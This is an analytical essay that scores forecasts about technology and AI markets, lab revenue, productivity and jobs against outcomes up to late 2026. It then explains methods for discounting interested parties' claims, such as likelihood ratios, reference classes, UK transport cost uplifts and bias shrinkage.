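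| Metaverse, 2030 (McKinsey) | Up to $5 trillion | Heading for about $0.09 trillion | 0.02, provisional |
| Growth in internet traffic over one year (attributed to UUNET) | 12.5 times | About 2 times | 0.16 |
| US mobile phones, 2000 (McKinsey) | 0.9 million | 109 million | 120 |
| Solar capacity, 2024 (International Energy Agency) | 180 gigawatts | About 1,860 gigawatts | 10 |

Under a strict rule, only the Internet of Things and online trade cases count. The internet traffic claim wasn't a forecast, and UUNET is neither a bank nor a consultancy. The mobile-phone forecast was never published, the energy agency sells nothing, and the metaverse forecasts haven't reached their target dates. The online trade forecasts share so many assumptions that they are close to one case.

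Two cases can support only a rough range. When a bank or consultancy publishes a dollar figure for a young technology during a boom, about half the forecast is a reasonable central guess for the outcome, and anything from a tenth of it to slightly more than all of it would be unsurprising. The outcome can also be close to nothing, as with the metaverse. Mobile phones and solar power outgrew forecasts by ten times or more, though neither forecaster was trying to sell the technology. This range is too wide to justify multiplying every AI forecast by 0.5, and the right adjustment also depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

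The range applies to forecasts of market size and total value. A forecast of GDP growth can't be wrong by a factor of 100 in the same way, because most of the growth would happen without the new technology. Only the growth attributed to AI is comparable to these earlier forecasts.

### Why the famous cases mislead

All these forecasts are well known because they went badly wrong or because they belong to a famous boom. Suppose banks made 100 technology forecasts, of which 60 were within a factor of two of the true figure, 30 were more than twice it and 10 were less than half of it. If journalists retell only the ten worst, a reader could easily conclude that such forecasts are always off by a factor of ten. People also remember the real cases that fit their view, such as the metaverse for sceptics and the mobile phone for enthusiasts.

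Missing outcomes create the opposite bias. Statisticians measure online trade because it became important, but people stop collecting data on technologies that flop. A reference class limited to technologies with good statistics will therefore leave out many of the worst overestimates. The inclusion rule should keep those cases, using a rough upper limit on the outcome, such as "less than $1 billion", where no proper figure exists. The rule also has to cover both booms and quiet periods. Otherwise, the forecaster should say that the class contains only forecasts made during booms and use it only for claims made during one.

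### Too late or too large?

A forecast can miss because the technology arrives late or because it never becomes as large as predicted. If the market is still growing steadily, the shortfall converts into a delay:

years late = ln(forecast ÷ outcome) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

The Internet of Things was at half its forecast in 2020. At the 23% annual growth McKinsey expects, it would catch up in a little over three years. American online business trade grew by 13.9% in 2004. At that rate, and using the Census Bureau's broad definition, it would have reached Forrester's forecast of $2.7 trillion about three years late. At 25.5% annual growth, the metaverse would not reach the low end of Citi's range until about 2050, a delay so long that it is hard to distinguish from an error in the forecast size.

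McKinsey's own breakdown also points to delay. Setting aside outside factors such as oil prices, it attributes 75% of the cut to its maximum estimate for 2025 to slower adoption and 25% to smaller benefits per user. That explanation somewhat suits McKinsey's commercial interests, since the firm sells help with adoption, and some of the factories stuck in pilot projects may never move past them.

In booms, technologies that survive seem to arrive later than forecast more often than earlier. This pattern doesn't hold for forecasting in general, because Fye and co-authors found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. The difference may be due to the commercial stakes of banks and consultancies, but it may also come from the choice of famous cases, or from comparing the spread of a technology with its invention.

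A technology that arrives five years late can lower a 2035 estimate as much as one that stays permanently smaller than forecast, but the right response to the first disappointing data is very different. If lateness is the likelier explanation, weak results in 2030 are a reason to push the forecast back a few years, and only a slowdown in adoption is a reason to shrink it.

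## How claims about AI since 2023 have turned out

Banks, chip analysts and laboratories have published forecasts about AI since 2023, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to score the record by the ratio of outcome to forecast. The results differ so much from one quantity to another that a single verdict on "AI forecasts" would be misleading.

The technology analyst Ben Bajarin offers a rule worth adopting before looking at any numbers: a newer forecast shows how expectations have moved, but "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong" (Bajarin 2026, *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*).

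### Spending and chips

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to increase their capital spending by about 20% that year. Spending grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The dollar amounts in the first three rows below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, except the $527 billion, which is Goldman's. The rest come from Bajarin.

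| Quantity | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler spending, 2024 | Start of 2024 | $185 billion (20% growth) | $241 billion | 1.3 |
| Hyperscaler spending, 2025 | Start of 2025 | $289 billion (20% growth) | $416 billion | 1.4 |
| Hyperscaler spending, 2026 | December 2025 | $527 billion | About $777 billion, partly estimated | 1.5 |
| Memory chip sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | 1.3 |
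| All chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | 0.98 |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | 1.1 |

Goldman and Vanguard may not count exactly the same companies, but that wouldn't explain misses this large. Many of these analysts work for banks that earn fees from the AI boom, which gives them a reason to forecast high, yet their forecasts were too low three years in a row. A forecaster who had halved the 2025 consensus, because older technologies reached about half of what banks predicted, would have been too low by a factor of almost three.

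Goldman's own analysts were more bullish than the consensus, and more accurate. In December 2025 they argued, based on past investment booms, that spending could exceed the consensus forecast of $527 billion by up to $200 billion. Although their bank stood to gain from that view, even $727 billion now looks slightly low.

Chip forecasts were also too low. A June 2023 model projected that the whole market for AI computing chips would be $125 billion in 2027, but Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in one quarter of its 2027 financial year. The comparison isn't exact, because that revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems. But four such quarters come to about $300 billion, so the forecast would be too low even if only half of that revenue came from chips.

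Bajarin says the early forecasts were off because they counted the wrong thing. One from March 2023 estimated how many chips it would take to train an assumed 40 to 60 large AI models over the next year or two. It left out most of the computing needed to run the models afterwards, and agents that work through long tasks turned out to need a great deal of it.

His firm, Creative Strategies, advises technology companies, and his article's suggestion that even today's forecasts may be too cautious suits its clients. By his own rule, the article is weaker evidence against the old forecasts than it looks, because five of the seven multiples in its opening list compare an old forecast with a newer forecast or model. The most striking multiple, "5.8 times", compares the $125 billion forecast with his firm's current model for 2027, which the article gives as $720 billion in one place and $770 billion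 in another. The table above uses only outcomes, apart from the 2026 estimate, and shows misses of up to about 50%.

### Laboratory revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown revenue projections to investors, who have more reason to invest if the numbers are high. Most of the projections became public through leaks. Some are for a full year's revenue, and others are for a run rate, which is recent revenue extended to 12 months.

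The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years* gives OpenAI's September 2024 projections, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025) gives the higher ones from March 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) gives Anthropic's run-rate targets, and Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* gives the company's sales forecast.

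| Quantity | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | September 2024 | $11.6 billion | About $13 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | March 2025 | $12.7 billion | About $13 billion | 1.0 |
| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | September 2024 | $25.6 billion | Heading for about $35 billion | 1.4 |
| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | March 2025 | $29.4 billion | Heading for about $35 billion | 1.2 |
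| OpenAI run rate, November 2026 | Latest internal target | About $62 billion | $50 billion | 0.8 |
| Anthropic run rate, end of 2026 | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $65 billion by July | 2.5–3.3 |
| Anthropic revenue, 2026 | Early 2026 | Up to $18 billion | $33.3 billion in nine months | 1.9 already |

The 2025 outcome comes from press reports, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive disputing that figure as too low. The $35 billion for 2026 is a rough sum of quarterly figures. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports 50% growth in the third quarter, which brings that quarter to about $10 billion. A $50 billion annual run rate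 adds $12.5 billion in the fourth.

OpenAI is beating the projections it gave investors in 2024 but missing its more recent targets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company's revenue run rate has hardly moved in two months and is about 20% below internal expectations. Whether OpenAI looks over-optimistic or cautious therefore depends on which projections its results are compared with.

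Anthropic's miss is far larger. Its run rate had passed $19 billion by early March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), and was already close to the company's base case for December. By the end of July the run rate was $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

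Run rates need care, though. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its own, and Landymore reports that the figure includes projected use of its products. The most reliable numbers here are in Anthropic's share filing, where a false statement can lead to lawsuits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Four times $17 billion is $68 billion, barely more than the July run rate. Either growth slowed sharply after July or the run rate exceeded the revenue that accountants would recognise. Nolan reports that quarterly growth did fall, from 144% to 47%.

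The two laboratories forecast too little revenue even though they were raising money, perhaps simply because their growth surprised them. But a laboratory that returns to investors every few months also gains from beating its last projection, much as listed companies gain from low earnings forecasts. The two laboratories also succeeded in a crowded field, and a fair reference class would include start-ups whose projections never leaked because the companies did not succeed.

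Anthropic and OpenAI were both too optimistic about their cash flow. Anthropic raised its revenue forecast but postponed the date when it expected to stop burning cash, Muppidi reported. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned. An investor can therefore infer little about a laboratory's profits from a forecast of its sales.

Outsiders who relied on precedent were also surprised. OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would reach $100 billion in 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. OpenAI may still miss its target, but the lack of precedent was weaker evidence against it than it seemed.

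### What the models can do

Leaders of AI labs often predict capabilities in words that can be read two ways, so it helps to score each prediction twice. The strict score is based on whether the prediction came true as worded and by the stated date, and the loose score on whether someone who acted on the general idea would have been well prepared.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. His company, Anthropic, sells coding tools, so he had a commercial stake in the claim. Taken literally, the prediction failed. Seven months after the deadline, Anthropic described its models in a share filing as writing "a large and growing share" of the company's code. If the share was still growing, the models weren't yet writing all of the code, and few companies are likely to use AI more heavily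 for coding than Anthropic.

His forecast held up well if read loosely. A software company that believed it in early 2025 and reorganised its engineering around AI would have been right to, and would have avoided having to catch up later. He was wrong about how fast the rest of the world would change its habits, a forecast about adoption as much as capability.

His other predictions are harder to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, quotes him as writing in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Because he wrote only that it "could", the claim can't be proved wrong even if powerful AI arrives later. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. That forecast can be proved wrong, and it falls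 due between January 2027 and January 2028.

The wider field has been moving towards the laboratories' view. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which AI researchers' median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. By Bajarin's rule, this doesn't prove anyone right, because it is a revised forecast and not an outcome. The survey's answers also moved by 10 to 15 years depending on the wording of the question.

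### Productivity and growth

The most quoted figure for AI's effect so far is Bank of America's estimate that AI is currently raising productivity by 0.1% a year. *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the estimate, which seems to be a calculation rather than a measurement. The arithmetic given for it uses Acemoglu's four inputs, with almost identical values, and comes to 0.66%.

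Acemoglu used those inputs to forecast the total gain over ten years, and 0.66% spread over ten years is about 0.07% a year, which rounds to 0.1%. If the bank got its figure this way, it has restated Acemoglu's forecast as a description of the present, and the figure is not independent evidence that he was right.

The low figure also isn't clearly a statement against interest. Lichtenberg notes that the same Bank of America report called AI bigger than electricity and the internet combined. To an investor, a tiny effect today and an enormous one later mean most of the gains are still to come.

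In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found "no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide ...". It also found a median productivity gain of 30% in customer support and software. The two findings are compatible. If those jobs made up 2% of all work and everyone in them gained 30%, national productivity would rise by only 0.6% in total, spread over the years the change took. Annual productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

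US productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, up from 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*. The acceleration began well before most firms had used AI, and Morningstar's analysts suggest that a shortage of workers pushed companies to invest in labour-saving equipment. A company selling AI could still cite the growth figures as evidence of the technology's impact.

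#### Did AI add anything to growth in 2025?

Another dispute is over how much building data centres adds to economic growth, regardless of how they are used. GDP counts investment and subtracts imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. Goldman's economists concluded that imports had cancelled out AI investment in 2025, so that its net contribution to US growth was zero.

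Morningstar's analysts estimate that AI contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth as officially measured, or 0.6 if statisticians measured computer equipment properly. They argue that Goldman's estimate of zero leaves out buildings and power and cooling equipment, and that companies' spending on AI services also counts as investment in the national accounts. If Morningstar describes Goldman's method correctly, a positive contribution seems more likely than zero. Goldman's estimate still deserves some credit, since a bank that profits from the AI boom had no obvious reason to report that it added nothing to growth.

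Neither number measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

#### Adoption

The forecasts that can be tested are about how quickly firms would adopt AI, and they were too early. Bajarin cites a survey in which chief technology officers expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. Later surveys of chief information officers found AI in production at 30% of firms in 2024 and 39% in 2025. In another survey, from 2024, 52% of respondents had at least one use of AI running, but only 10% had one in production at scale.

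Official figures are lower still. The US Census Bureau finds that about 20% of firms use AI, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Other surveys find that over 40% of workers use it, and that over half of the clients of Ramp, an expense-management company whose clients lean towards technology firms, pay for it. A Federal Reserve report gave good reasons to prefer the Census figure, and found that much of the gap closes when every survey gives large firms more weight.

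When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives, 80% said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. In November 2026, economists told Fed chairman Kevin Warsh that AI use was "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

### White-collar jobs

Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs runs to 2030. People are already misquoting it. SIEPR's otherwise careful review, for example, says he predicted the loss of half of *all* white-collar jobs. Anthropic's economists published three scenarios of their own in September 2026, and the headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, comes from the worst one. The scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

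The strongest recent evidence on the pessimistic side comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the US, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

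The researchers say that higher interest rates and the after-effects of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. Their estimate of missing jobs also depends on the trend line, and would be smaller if the trend were slower. The fall in employment doesn't depend on the trend line.

SIEPR's review gives evidence against the idea that AI is putting large numbers of people out of work. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. If AI were causing large job losses, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

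Both findings can be true. The Burning Glass researchers think firms are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off. The government survey behind the unemployment figures sorts unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers misses these graduates too. SIEPR does find that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

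It is still unclear whether AI caused that. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and before ChatGPT existed. With controls for other causes, the best-known study of young workers shows a noticeable decline only from 2024, when AI becomes a more plausible cause.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from interested parties. Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They found slower wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mainly affecting office jobs. Employers attributed about 40% of the layoffs they announced in May 2026 to AI,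 up from 4.5% in 2025, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. But employers have a stake too, because attributing layoffs to AI adoption sounds better to shareholders than admitting to overhiring.

If the 50% loss of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei forecast over five years were happening at a steady rate, about 15% of those jobs would have gone in the first eighteen months. Burning Glass found that the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, and almost unchanged elsewhere. Postings aren't the same as jobs, and Amodei didn't say the losses would come at a steady rate. The losses so far look smaller than his forecast would suggest, but they are where he predicted them.

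### Forecasts that aren't due yet

Most of the boldest claims are about dates that are still years away. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation within a decade. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, in a paper summarised by Windfall Trust, calculated how productive AI would have to become to justify the hyperscalers' spending, and concluded that GDP would be 5% to 58% higher by 2030. OpenAI expects revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

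| Claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue of $55 billion | 2027 | Already above that pace |
| OpenAI: revenue of $100 billion | 2029, then 2028, then perhaps 2027 | Half that pace, and flat |
| Amodei: Nobel-level models in several fields | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | 2030 | Behind a straight line |
| Wachter and Wachter: GDP at least 5% higher | 2030 | No sign in productivity data |
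| Acemoglu: TFP about 0.7% higher | About 2034 | Too small to detect so far |
| McKinsey: 11 million workers change occupation | About 2036 | Open |
| Goldman Sachs: world GDP 7% higher | Ten years after widespread adoption | The clock may not have started |

The date in the second row moved earlier twice. In September 2024, OpenAI projected that it would reach $100 billion in 2029. In 2025 it changed the date to 2028, and Altman then hinted at 2027. His hint came a year before growth stalled.

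### How the sceptics did

Sceptics earn attention and book sales from being believed, and the same rules apply to them.

The skeptics' worst miss is the claim that AI can never be profitable, which Morningstar lists as a myth. Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 is enough to refute it. A weaker claim, that laboratories will take longer to make money than their investors hope, is holding up well. Anthropic went on to make a loss, and Landymore reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in a single quarter.

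Predictions that AI progress would stall have done badly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The title gives no date or measure, so it can't be strictly scored as right or wrong, and neither can Amodei's claim about what "could" happen. Still, anyone who planned for a stall was badly prepared for the next four years. Marcus could fairly reply that he also warned that AI was unreliable, which is why firms still check its work.

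Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who proposes a different design for AI, argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. It is too early to judge that forecast either, but it is much closer to the laboratories' timelines than his reputation suggests.

Sceptics who doubted that AI would change the economy quickly have the best record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", expected organisations to absorb it slowly whatever the models could do, and the adoption figures fit. These figures don't refute the optimists, though, because electricity also took decades to show up in productivity statistics. Both camps should have expected a roughly similar small effect after four years, so it does little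 to show which is right.

### Are interested parties better on inputs than on effects?

People with a stake in AI seem to have been reliable about spending and capabilities but unreliable about when these would affect the economy. Only some of this pattern holds up on closer examination.

The spending forecasts were 30% to 50% too low within a year or so, and Anthropic's run-rate targets were wrong by a factor of two or three. These forecasts weren't inflated, but the errors were too large to call them reliable. The errors also weren't independent, because the laboratories' computing bills are the cloud companies' revenue, and that revenue justifies buying more chips. Spending, chips and laboratory sales are something like one boom that almost everybody underestimated. If it had ended in 2024, the same forecasts might now look reckless. Banerjee and colleagues found that analysts overreact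 to news about capital spending, which is a reason to expect forecasts to be too high when the boom slows.

The evidence that interested parties were too early about AI's use and economic effects is weaker than it appears. Hardly any bank or laboratory promised a measurable effect on GDP by 2026. Goldman's economists expected the effect on US growth to begin in 2027, so its absence today, if anything, supports their forecast. The clearest errors of timing are about adoption, but the technology officers who expected universal use by 2024 were buying AI, not selling it. Amodei's prediction about code is therefore the main case of an interested party who was right about the technology but too early about its use.

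There is still good reason to think the pattern will last. A cloud company sets its own capital spending, so it can make its spending forecasts come true. An AI laboratory has a lot of influence over what its next model can do and some over its sales. But neither decides when a customer, such as an insurer, reorganises its work. The Internet of Things followed the same pattern, since the sensors worked but some factories never got past the pilot stage.

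### Stake or knowledge?

In 2023, insiders expected more from AI than most people did, and their expectations for spending, revenue and capabilities turned out to be more accurate. They may have known something others didn't, or their financial stake may have led them to guess high and they happened to be right.

Insiders' revenue projections turned out too low, so a financial stake can't explain all of their errors. The projections are also hard to explain by superior knowledge. In October 2025, Anthropic's managers knew at least as much about its business as anyone, yet their best case for revenue at the end of 2026 was less than half of what the company had reached by July of that year.

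Surveys that ask people inside and outside the industry the same questions allow a more direct comparison. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI professionals forecast faster growth than economists did for the 2040s, but not for this decade. If having a stake in AI biased all their forecasts, it should have raised both. The gap appears only in the forecasts that can't be checked for 20 years, which is consistent with motivated belief, but also with a sincere expectation that the technology will matter more once it has had time to spread.

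Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Speakers who disagreed about AI and jobs usually differed over causes and forecasts, such as whether workers who lose their jobs will find others without government help, and seldom over present facts. If insiders' optimism came from facts that outsiders lacked, more of the disagreements should have been about facts. But podcast guests may keep their best information to themselves, and the study didn't look at anyone's financial interests.

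Selection fits this evidence better than either of the other explanations. People who already thought AI would become very important went to work on it, and for three years events have mostly matched their expectations. This supports their view, but it counts as one piece of evidence, however many of them share that view. Karger and colleagues' questions about 2030 will allow a better test, because people in the industry and economists have both forecast the same quantities for the same date.

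## Calculating the discount

A forecaster who knows how a type of source has erred in the past still has to turn that knowledge into an adjusted number. The right formula depends on the kind of claim and how much evidence there is about the source.

| Method | Kind of claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Yes or no | Two judgements about when the source would make the claim |
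| Reference-class ratio | An amount of money | A few similar forecasts and their outcomes |
| Bias correction with shrinkage | A growth rate, or any number with a baseline | The usual error of this type of source, and how much it varies |
| Regression on past forecasts | A number that the source forecasts regularly | Dozens of forecasts by the same source, with outcomes |

### Yes-or-no claims

Suppose a company that sells AI agents announces that they will answer most customer service calls to large American firms by 2030. You had put the chance at 20%. If this really is coming, the company would almost certainly say so, with a probability of 0.9. But the announcement is also good for sales, so you think the company would have made it with a probability of 0.6 even if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and it multiplies the odds:

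new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

A 20% chance means odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375).

If the company would make the claim with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. It shouldn't fall below 20%, because a company's enthusiasm for its product isn't evidence that the claim is false. Silence can lower the estimate if the company had the chance to make the claim. If the probability of silence is 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the estimate drops to 6%.

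Statements against interest have much higher likelihood ratios. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that most of a company's customers have cancelled. The company has a 30% chance of admitting this if it is true and a 1% chance of saying it if it is false. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises your estimate to 88%.

Both inputs are guesses, so it helps to try other values. As the chance of a false announcement rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the answer falls from 31% to 22%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

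The method fails when you would hear a claim no matter which company made it. If ten companies sell agents and a newspaper will quote any that makes the claim, at least one probably will, whether or not it's true, so the ratio for "some company said so" is almost exactly 1. Multiplying ratios is also risky, because the claims may not be independent. If two companies with ratios of 1.5 reached the same conclusion separately, their combined ratio is 2.25, which raises a probability of 20% to 36%. If the second company took its conclusion from the first one's press release, the probability rises only to about 27%.

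### Amounts of money

For a market size or a total value, a forecaster can multiply the claim by the typical ratio of outcome to forecast in a reference class:

adjusted forecast = claim × e^(average of ln(outcome ÷ forecast))

Suppose a consultancy forecasts an $800 billion market, and three comparable forecasts had ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The geometric mean of those ratios is 0.5, so the adjusted forecast is $400 billion.

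The range around it matters more. The three logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.69. If that were the true spread, there would be an 80% chance of an outcome between $165 billion and $970 billion. But three cases are too few to establish the spread that precisely, and the standard correction for a small sample (Student's t-distribution) widens the range to between $90 billion and $1.8 trillion, which puts the original claim well inside it.

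The $400 billion is also a median. The average outcome is higher, at about $510 billion even with the narrower spread. Doubling and halving are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, but doubling adds $400 billion while halving removes only $200 billion. Someone adding up expected revenue should use the average.

#### How the British government does it

British officials have adjusted the forecasts of interested parties in this way for more than 20 years. People who propose a railway want it approved, and they tend to underestimate its cost. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, calls the remedy reference class forecasting. The planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. The calculation makes little use of the new project's details, which its promoters know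 best and are most likely to be optimistic about.

The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to compile the figures. Of the 172 projects in the road class, half had overrun by 15% or less, and 80% by 32% or less. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of covering the cost, and £132 million for an 80% chance. The percentage that planners add is called an uplift. The department's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) gives newer uplifts, which are lower for projects at a later stage of planning.

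| Project | 2004 uplift, 50% chance of staying in budget | 2004 uplift, 80% chance | 2024 uplift, first stage | 2024 uplift, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 46% | 20% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 56% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 55% | 28% |
| IT systems | – | – | 69% | 42% |

Other departments can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. For capital costs, they start at 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and software development.

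The first recorded use of the transport uplifts was on a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. Its promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for optimism and unforeseen costs. The engineering firm Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the 57% rail uplift instead and got £400 million. Arup found little justification for a smaller uplift. A public inquiry into the trams followed, and *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that planners who lower an uplift without objective evidence may put the optimism back into the estimate.

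The same rule should apply to anyone who argues that AI is different from earlier technologies and deserves a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Analysts' forecasts of spending on data centres have been too low three years in a row, which is objective evidence for a higher ratio on spending, but not on the value that customers will get.

Claims about AI are mostly about its benefits, so forecasts of passenger numbers are a closer precedent than cost estimates. Flyvbjerg reports that rail passenger numbers were on average 51% below forecast, while road traffic was 9.5% above. Transport planners make both kinds of forecast, but cities compete for national money to build railways, and Flyvbjerg thinks this competition leads them to exaggerate.

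Flyvbjerg helped design the uplifts, so he has a stake in the method. But the Department for Transport lists several later tests by other researchers in which reference classes improved accuracy, including one on 420 Turkish building projects and one on 56 projects of other kinds.

#### When a ratio misleads

An uplift that gives a project an 80% chance of staying within budget includes a safety margin, so the resulting cost estimate is higher than a best guess. A pension fund may sensibly plan on a similarly cautious, low figure for AI's benefits, but if it publishes that figure as its forecast, it replaces the source's bias with its own.

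Logarithms don't work for zero or negative numbers. A technology that earned nothing needs a small positive value instead, such as 1% of the forecast, and this choice can greatly change the average when there are few cases. A growth effect that might be negative needs a different method.

Ratios also stop working once the sources know about them. If every consultancy knew that readers halved its forecasts, some would double them.

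### Growth rates

Now suppose a bank claims that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Your baseline is 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, so you see about a two-in-three chance that the answer is between 0 and 1. The claim is made up of three parts:

claim = truth + bias + noise

*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* uses nearly the same equation for combining medical studies of uneven quality. You think estimates from banks like this one are usually 0.5 points too high. This bank might have no bias or twice as much, so you give the bias a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4.

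Subtracting the expected bias gives a corrected claim of 1.0. The remaining question is how far to move towards it from the baseline. Call the share of the distance w. Your error will then consist of (1 − w) times the error in your baseline, plus w times the error left in the corrected claim. If those errors are unrelated, the expected squared error is:

(1 − w)² × baseline variance + w² × (bias variance + noise variance)

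A small w leaves too much of the baseline's error, and a large w brings in too much of the claim's. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

w = baseline variance ÷ (baseline variance + bias variance + noise variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16) = 0.38. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.38 × (1.0 − 0.5), or 0.69 points. Its variance is the baseline variance times (1 − w), which gives a standard deviation of 0.39.

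| What the forecaster allows for | Estimate (points a year) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: takes the claim at face value | 1.50 | 0 |
| Noise | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Noise and the expected bias | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Noise, the expected bias and uncertainty about the bias | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The last two rows show the two parts of the discount separately. Subtracting the expected bias lowers the estimate by 0.3 points without making it less certain. Giving the claim less weight because its bias is uncertain lowers the estimate by another 0.1 points and widens the range.

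These two adjustments can move your estimate in opposite directions. If the bank had claimed only 0.8 points, the corrected claim would be 0.3, and your estimate would fall from 0.5 to 0.42. The bank's figure would lower your estimate even though it is above your baseline, because an optimistic bank would probably have claimed more if your baseline were right. Giving the claim less weight would then raise the estimate back towards 0.5.

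*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied both adjustments to medical evidence. Experts judged the biases in eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy. Correcting for those biases moved the combined estimate by only about 10%, towards a larger effect, but nearly tripled its variance. Most of the discount was therefore extra uncertainty, and simply cutting the estimate would have moved it in the wrong direction.

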